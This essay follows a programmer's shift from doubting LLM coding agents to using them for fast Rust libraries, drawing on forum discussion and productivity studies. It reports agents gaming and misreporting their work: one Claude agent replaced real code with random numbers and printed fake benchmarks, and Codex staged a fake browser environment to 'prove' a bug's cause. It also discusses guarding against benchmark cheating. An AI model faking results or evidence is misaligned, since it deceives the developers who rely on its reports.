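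The smallest number whose digits add up to 30 is 3,999. The program added its hexadecimal digits instead, which are F9F, where F stands for 15, so it got 39 and skipped the number. The largest is 99,930. A million random draws nearly always include both, so the correct answer is nearly always 95,931, whereas the hexadecimal method usually gives 99,735. Running the slow program and the fast one on the same list would expose the mistake immediately. Three rounds later, Woolf had a correct program that was 95 times as fast as the original.

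In *3rd January 2025* (2025), an entry on his link blog, Simon Willison summed up the experiment as "It works! Kind of". The essay cites the experiment as evidence that telling a model to improve its output helps. It is decent evidence of this for the speed of one short program, but it does not show whether the fine helped, because Woolf changed several other things in the prompt at the same time.

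As with the SQLite code, Woolf got ideas from Claude, including numba, a library he had never used that makes Python code much faster. But Claude's code never removed duplicates, although a million numbers drawn from 100,000 possible values must include a great many.

### Where models were less useful

Woolf spent most of his working time on data science, where LLMs helped him less. He used polars, a fairly new Python library for handling tables of data, instead of the much older pandas. Models kept making up polars functions that resembled pandas ones. For example, pandas sorts a table with `sort_values` and polars with `sort`, so a model trained on far more pandas code may call `sort_values` in polars, where it does not exist. Woolf had to search the documentation to find out which functions existed, and he got tired of it.

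Woolf did not use LLMs to analyse large amounts of data either, because they are unreliable at producing the results of calculations as text. Some APIs let the model run code on the data instead, but he thought this would cost too much at his scale. He made his charts with ggplot2, a library for the programming language R, using techniques he had not changed since 2017. He spent most of the time deciding whether the data points were too big or too small to read, and he didn't think an LLM could help with that.

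Most of these verdicts depend on whether the task is common in training data and whether the answer is easy to check. Regular expressions are both common and easy to check. The SQLite callback combined familiar parts in an unusual way and was hard to test, so Woolf took only ideas from the model's answer. The effort of fixing an answer also matters. With polars, an invented function is easy to detect because the program stops with an error, but finding the right one takes time. The charts are an exception. They are easy to check and ggplot2 is popular, but a model would have saved Woolf little work.

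Several readers had similar experiences. surgical_fire found LLMs more accurate with more widely used libraries and more ordinary tasks. But when protocolture asked about less common parts of pandas, a popular library, the model kept suggesting an outdated function.

Readers mainly dealt with this by supplying the missing knowledge. Willison, who posts as simonw, pasted a new library's documentation, or even all of its code, into the prompt. He said this worked well for libraries of up to about 50,000 tokens. He also let OpenAI's models search the web. He once asked a model to move code to Google's new recommended library without naming the library, and the model found it, read the documentation and made the change. joshuacc had trouble with React Router, a library for building websites, until he told the model to fetch the latest documentation whenever it needed to use the library.

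This does not always work. stefan_ could not get Claude 3.5 to use the current version of TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running AI models, even after pointing it to the documentation. Still, Woolf could easily have tried pasting in the relevant polars pages, and he did not mention doing so. Another reader, tptacek, argued that a coding agent would catch the invented functions by itself.

### Inline suggestions

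Woolf found GitHub Copilot's inline code suggestions distracting. Whenever one appeared, he had to stop writing, review it and then resume, which he says "destroys my focus". He judged Copilot's effect on his productivity to be neutral overall, so he didn't think it was worth its price.

There is some evidence that reviewing takes a lot of time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Between the Lines*, recorded 21 programmers using Copilot and had them label what they were doing at each moment. The programmers spent about 22% of their time thinking about or checking suggestions, more than on any other activity. But suggestions can save more time than they take. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those without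 it.

Neither study measured concentration, so Woolf's complaint may be true of him whatever the average results were. Writing a simple web server is also the kind of common task where suggestions are usually right. Someone who works in polars will have to reject more of them, so each interruption is less likely to help.

Late in 2025, Woolf's colleagues encouraged him to try Copilot again, this time giving whole tasks to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. He found it no help with data science because its notebooks were too long. It did better with another Pillow job, cutting a grid of images into separate pictures. It mixed up rows and columns, but he easily fixed this with more specific prompts, and the time he saved made him more optimistic about agents.

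## Coding agents and vibe coding: the refusal, the objections and the reversal

In May 2025 Woolf rejected coding agents without having tried the best-known ones. He had little desire to experiment with Claude Code (Anthropic's agent) or Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent). Nine months later he was using agents to rewrite standard data science libraries.

### The case against agents

Woolf's argument had four parts:

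1. Agents and MCP are a rebranding of an idea from 2022.
2. They open up no use that was not already possible when LangChain appeared.
3. They can burn through money without solving the problem.
4. A professional should stand behind code only if he is fully confident in its implementation.

The idea from 2022 is ReAct, which Yao and colleagues described in a paper of that name. A model working on a question can write a request to use a tool, such as a search engine. A program runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes either another request or an answer. A coding agent does the same with tools that edit files and run programs. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect tools to models, so that the developer of a calendar tool does not have to write a new connection for every AI application. Woolf called the standardisation an "objective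 improvement", but found even simple MCP set-ups more confusing than the older ones.

Woolf was right about where agents came from, but an old idea can become useful once it works reliably. Suppose a job takes 30 steps and any failed step ruins it. An agent that fails one step in ten will finish the job about 4% of the time, and one that fails one step in 200 will finish it about 86% of the time. Woolf acknowledged that agents had become more reliable because models followed prompts better and could take in more text, but he had not found a use for them.

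Woolf's evidence about the cost of coding agents was second-hand "horror stories" of people who accidentally spent hundreds of dollars without solving their problem. He thought vibe coding could get him 80% of the way, which was good enough for a quick personal app or something released with a disclaimer, but he didn't think it excused knowingly shipping substandard code in a serious project.

He also admitted that agents should in theory resolve his complaints about unreliable code, because they check their own work. He said a post on Hacker News might change his mind completely.

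### The objections

In minimaxir's discussion thread, tptacek was confused that Woolf complained about LLMs inventing polars functions but passed over coding agents, which correct such errors. An agent runs the code it has written, and if a function does not exist, it gets an error message, changes the call and tries again, often without the user noticing.

tptacek wrote that such a program "doesn't compile", which is not quite true of Python. As dragonwriter explained, Python does compile a program, but it looks up a function's name only when it reaches the line that calls it. Suppose a script spends 40 minutes cleaning a polars table and then calls a pandas function. The error will appear after 40 minutes. If the bad call is in a part of the script that handles empty files, and the agent tests it only on full ones, the error will not appear until somebody supplies an empty file. tptacek's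 reply therefore works for Python only if the agent runs the line with the mistake in it.

usrbinbash objected that invented functions are the most benign kind of mistake. Code can run perfectly well and still have a logical error, a security hole or a missing feature. The hexadecimal bug in Woolf's "write better code" experiment was like this. usrbinbash also saw no point in having the model write tests, since nobody should trust its tests if they cannot trust its code. This goes too far, because a test is often much easier to check than the code. Anyone can see that a function for adding up digits should return 30 for 3,999.

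The most alarming story came from stefan_, who had asked Claude 3.7 in Cursor for a C++ program that would run an AI model 100 times and measure its speed. The agent first used an outdated version of Nvidia's TensorRT library. It fixed that, but then could not connect the program to the library. It wrote two more build scripts and two test files, none of which helped. Finally it replaced all the useful parts of the program with a random number generator, printed fake benchmark results, updated the project's documentation and declared success. mountainriver replied that LLMs were not good at deep machine-learning problems yet, which may explain the failure but does not excuse the fake results.

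zoogeny had a different complaint, which was that Woolf claimed to be an experienced user while having no experience with the latest tools. When another reader suggested that Woolf was worried about surprise bills, minimaxir answered that he was more worried about "wasting money and not getting proportionate value out of it".

That is a good reason not to buy a subscription, but it doesn't justify refusing to try an agent for an afternoon. steveklabnik, who had used an agent a little, put the cost at about $10 an hour or less. zoogeny, who used agents every day, said that one got stuck a couple of times a week, and that he lost at most five minutes each time because he could undo its changes with git, a version-control program. Woolf was entitled to ignore a tool that did not interest him, but he needed more evidence to claim that agents had no new use.

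### Woolf tries again

Woolf (2026) described his change of mind in *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail*, published on 27 February. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mostly disappointed him, but just before Thanksgiving 2025 Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Woolf found the timing suspicious, because companies like to release underwhelming products when nobody is paying attention. He had no friends or family in San Francisco, so he had plenty of time to test it.

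He began by asking Opus to write an AGENTS.md file for Python, with the more important rules in capitals. He then added his own preferences. For example, the agent had to use polars instead of pandas and keep passwords in a file that git would not publish. He added a rule whenever the agent did something he disliked, and one of the rules bans emoji.

Woolf also wrote long prompts, although Anthropic's guide suggested short, open-ended requests. He thought an agent given a short request would behave like a "literal genie" and miss requirements he had not mentioned. He put each prompt in its own file and told the agent to implement it. He then reviewed the result by hand and saved it in git with a note of which prompt had produced it.

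His first test was a program to save information about every video on a YouTube channel in an SQLite database. He chose it because he had written a similar program in 2021 and could judge the code. Opus's version worked the first time, collected data on up to 20,000 videos and was more robust than his own. It also printed his API key, the password for YouTube's service, in its log. Woolf added another rule, but mostly blamed YouTube for encouraging programmers to put the key in the web address of each request. He had a point, but usrbinbash had warned about this kind of fault, a security hole in a program that otherwise runs correctly.

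Woolf then moved on to Rust, a language that produces very fast programs and whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Earlier models had always failed his Rust tests. With Opus, he made icon-to-image, which turns icon fonts into pictures, in about ten prompts. Large icons came out with straight edges instead of curves because Woolf had told the agent to use an unsuitable library. Opus confirmed the problem by searching the web and switched to another library.

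miditui, a program for composing music in a text terminal, had more bugs. Opus could not see the terminal, and it often forgot to allow for scrolling, so that clicks landed in the wrong place. Woolf had spent five years testing software whose code he could not read, and he found the bugs by playing with the program. Opus fixed them easily once he had described them, sometimes with a screenshot. Someone without that background might have had a much worse time.

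### Making code faster

Woolf next tried to have agents write faster versions of machine-learning algorithms than the existing libraries offered. He used OpenAI's Codex, and gave it eight prompts for each algorithm:

1. Write the package, and benchmarks with realistic amounts of data.
2. Clean up the code and optimise it further.
3. Look for weaknesses in extreme cases, and estimate how much each solution would help.
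4. Cut every benchmark to 60% of its running time, and repeat until the gains stop, without tailoring the code to the benchmark data.
5. Do so again by tuning the code to the input data and the processor.
6. Make the package usable from Python.
7. Compare it with an existing Python package.
8. Face an accusation of possible cheating, and bring the output closer to that of a trusted implementation.

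Woolf described the target, cutting run time to 60% of its previous value, as "1.4x faster", though it means about 1.67 times as fast. Two rounds that just met it would cut a ten-second benchmark to 3.6 seconds. He then had Codex and Opus take turns optimizing the code. Codex often made it 1.5 to 2 times as fast, and Opus then sped it up by even more. Finally, Opus had to reduce the differences from the trusted implementation without slowing any benchmark by more than 5%.

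These are the speedups he reported:

| Algorithm | What it does | Compared with the Python package | Compared with a Rust package |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP | Draws a map with similar items close together | 9–30 times as fast | 2–10 times |
| HDBSCAN | Groups similar items into clusters | 3–10 times | 23–100 times |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Predicts by combining many small decision trees | 24–42 times in training, 1–5 in prediction (xgboost) | 1.1–1.5 times |

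All these figures come from Woolf's own benchmarks on one MacBook Pro. The xgboost result is the most surprising, because xgboost is a mature library written largely in C++. The gap could be real, but it could also depend on the data size or xgboost's settings, which Woolf doesn't give in the post.

The comparison with treeboost, a Rust package for boosted trees, also needs some caution. On the first test, treeboost was four times as fast as Woolf's code. He "took offense" and told Opus to make his package win in all benchmarks, which it did. A benchmark is weaker evidence once someone has optimised the code to win it, and new data would be a fairer test.

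Woolf said he was combining these algorithms into a library with the placeholder name rustlearn. It had not come out under that name by late April 2026. The rustlearn listed on ecosyste.ms, an index of software packages, is an unrelated project by maciejkula whose last version dates from 2018. No one who discussed the post on Hacker News or Lobsters, another programming forum, reported rerunning the benchmarks. They could not have rerun those for the algorithms in the table without the code.

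Woolf did release one package, nndex, to give sceptics something to check. Given one text embedding, it finds the most similar ones in a collection. He reported that on a Mac, it was one to five times as fast as numpy, the standard Python library for numerical work, when looking up a single item. In a footnote, he conceded that numpy was still faster on Windows and Linux.

He returned to the subject in September with *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (Woolf, 2026). He reported speedups of 2 to 20 times, depending on the domain, "if given appropriate guardrails and constraints". He included his prompts and benchmark results, which makes these claims much easier to check than February's.

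Woolf used the speedups to argue against people who say that AI only copies code from GitHub. He reasoned that code faster than anything that exists cannot have been stolen. This does not follow, because an agent could copy a trick from a graphics program and use it to speed up a clustering algorithm. The result would be new as a whole but still contain copied code.

### Agents that cheat

The accusation in Woolf's eighth prompt sounds like a joke, but the second half of that prompt is sensible. For an algorithm that predicts numbers, he told the agent to minimise the mean absolute error between its predictions and the trusted ones:

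$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i - b_i|$$

Here $a_i$ is the new program's prediction for item $i$, $b_i$ is the trusted program's, and $n$ is the number of items. If the new program predicts 10, 20 and 30 and the trusted program predicts 10, 21 and 32, the error is 1. A program that printed random numbers, like stefan_'s fake benchmark, would have a very large error. Comparing the two programs also addresses much of usrbinbash's objection to tests, because the correct answers come from a program the agent did not write.

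The check is harder to apply to UMAP. Two good maps of the same data can look different, and a program can save time by drawing a slightly worse one. Woolf said all his results were within a "similarity tolerance" but did not specify the tolerance.

He also added rules against two practices that he did not count as cheating but that spoil a benchmark. An agent might store earlier answers, so that later runs have less to do, or run several benchmarks at once, so that they slow each other down.

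An agent can also fake evidence that its work is correct. Luu, in *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, recalls asking Codex to find which change had introduced a bug. Codex named several wrong ones and then a plausible one. When he asked for proof, it produced a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu found the video convincing, but something felt wrong, so he tried both versions by hand. Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the bug.

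Even a low rate of cheating would add up over a long job. If each of Woolf's eight prompts carried an independent 1% risk of cheating, the chance of at least one instance would be about 8%. At 5% per prompt, it would be about 34%. Checking the output against a trusted program every time is therefore worth the trouble.

### Could he stand by the code?

In 2025 Woolf would stand by code only if he was "fully confident in its implementation". He says he is "not very proficient in Rust", and he could not tell whether the agents' code was what a good Rust programmer would write. He saw no obvious signs of bad code, and he had the agents run Clippy, a program that points out common Rust mistakes. He also rejected the idea that Rust code that compiles must be roughly correct, because its logic can still be wrong.

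nndex comes closest to meeting his old standard. Its description on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, discloses that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote most of it. Woolf adds that he personally reviewed all of the code, added many tests and gave it the same care as something written from scratch. The calculation is also simple, and numpy supplies the correct answers.

ballin, a simulation of bouncing balls, does not meet the standard. When Woolf had Opus upgrade its physics library, the program started to crash. He traced the errors to the library but could not produce a small example to send to its developers, or rule out a mistake by Opus. He put this down to having used only agents to write the program. But ballin is a toy, and his 2025 essay had allowed vibe coding for small personal apps.

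rustlearn would be the real test, since other people might base their work on it. In February Woolf held its algorithms back because they needed extra care and testing, which is consistent with his old principle. Still, he had begun to rely less on understanding the code and more on testing what it does. This is a reasonable standard, and most people who use numpy have never read its code either. Luu goes further, and says that the best software quality he has seen came from heavy testing with no human review at all. But it is not the standard Woolf set in 2025, and he did not say that he had changed it.

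### What made the difference

Woolf mainly credited the new model, and he was not alone. Willison (2026) places Woolf's post in the genre of "OK, coding agents got good in November" and elsewhere calls that month an inflection point, naming GPT-5.1 as well as Opus 4.5. But Woolf changed several things at once. When he used Sonnet, he had no AGENTS.md file and had not researched how to prompt agents. By the time he used Opus, he had the file and had done the research. He would have needed to test Sonnet with the same file and prompts to find out how much of the improvement came from the model.

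When minimaxir (2026) posted the article on Hacker News, 7777777phil attributed the good results to detailed AGENTS.md files and to "someone who knows Rust" steering the agent. The second reason is odd, given what Woolf had written about his knowledge of Rust. His knowledge of data science and experience as a tester probably mattered more.

ivraatiems wrote that the tools now produced code nearly as good as his own, or just as good, with guidance. rudiksz rejected this "out of hand", having seen what Claude could and couldn't do. Willison replied that anyone not getting usable code from modern Claude didn't know how to use it. None of them gave an example. sarkarsh suggested that both ivraatiems and rudiksz were describing their experience accurately, and that results vary enormously with the set-up around the model.

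On Lobsters, where facundoolano shared the article, some readers doubted that Woolf had ever been a sceptic. One quoted an older post where he said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made him rethink his dislike of coding assistants, and concluded that "I was a skeptic until now" was his shtick. Another defended him by distinguishing people who oppose LLMs in general from people who doubt a particular claim at a particular time. Woolf's scepticism about agents was plainly of the second kind.

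A better criticism concerned his claim that Opus 4.5 and its successors were "an order of magnitude" better than models released months earlier. The phrase should mean about ten times better, but he had not measured the difference. Among other readers, one had never had trouble getting good Rust code from almost any model, while another had seen Claude 4 repeatedly get stuck on Rust's memory rules but found that this hardly ever happened from version 4.5 on.

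Developers also disagree about the value of AGENTS.md. Jeff (2026) says in *N things I believe about coding with LLMs* that developers should not bother with such files, because models do not reliably follow long lists of instructions and instead copy the style of the existing code. Woolf reported that Opus followed every rule in his file. Their experiences may differ because Woolf was mostly starting new projects, which had no existing code to copy.

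Newer models may need less instruction. In July 2026, Woolf (minimaxir) commented on logickkk1's *GPT-5.6* thread, quoting OpenAI's advice to use shorter prompts with that model. In the same guide, OpenAI still told developers to state important constraints and criteria for success, so Woolf's speed targets and accuracy checks would still belong in his prompts, but some of his longer instructions might not.

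Lynch (2026) writes in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?* that agent software has improved less than the models. He asked OpenCode, an open-source agent, to add passphrases to his file-sharing app. It split the work into ten parts and did them one at a time, though he thought it could have done them in parallel.

### Money and time

By July 2026 Woolf's old money problem had reversed, and he now disliked wasting usage he had paid for. He had moved from Codex's $20-a-month plan to the $100 one because he kept reaching the five-hour usage limit. The plan also has a weekly limit, so each week's allowance is worth about $25. He kept a browser window open to watch his usage and set phone reminders for when the limits would reset.

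Then OpenAI began resetting the weekly limit without warning, six times in two weeks. Almost every time, Woolf still had at least half of his allowance left, and he felt that he had "wasted" $12. He started inventing projects to use it up before the next reset. In February he had written that he was not burning out and had formed a habit of coding for fun for an hour a day, but in July he wondered if he was burnt out and needed a break.

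A fixed price removes the risk of an accidental bill for hundreds of dollars. But in 2025 Woolf had asked whether agents gave value in proportion to their cost, and using up the allowance does not show that they do. Some of his projects were clearly worth having, but by his own account he built others as an excuse to test GPT-5.6.

He did not time his work either, and programmers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When it was allowed, the developers usually used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed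 it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. These were the tools available when Woolf wrote his essay, so he probably lost little time by refusing to use them on code he already knew well.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported on it in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

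Neither trial covers Woolf's main use of agents, starting new projects in a language he did not know well. He believed some of these projects would have taken him months by himself. METR's developers got this kind of estimate wrong, but Woolf's would have to be off by a very large factor for the agents to have saved him no time.
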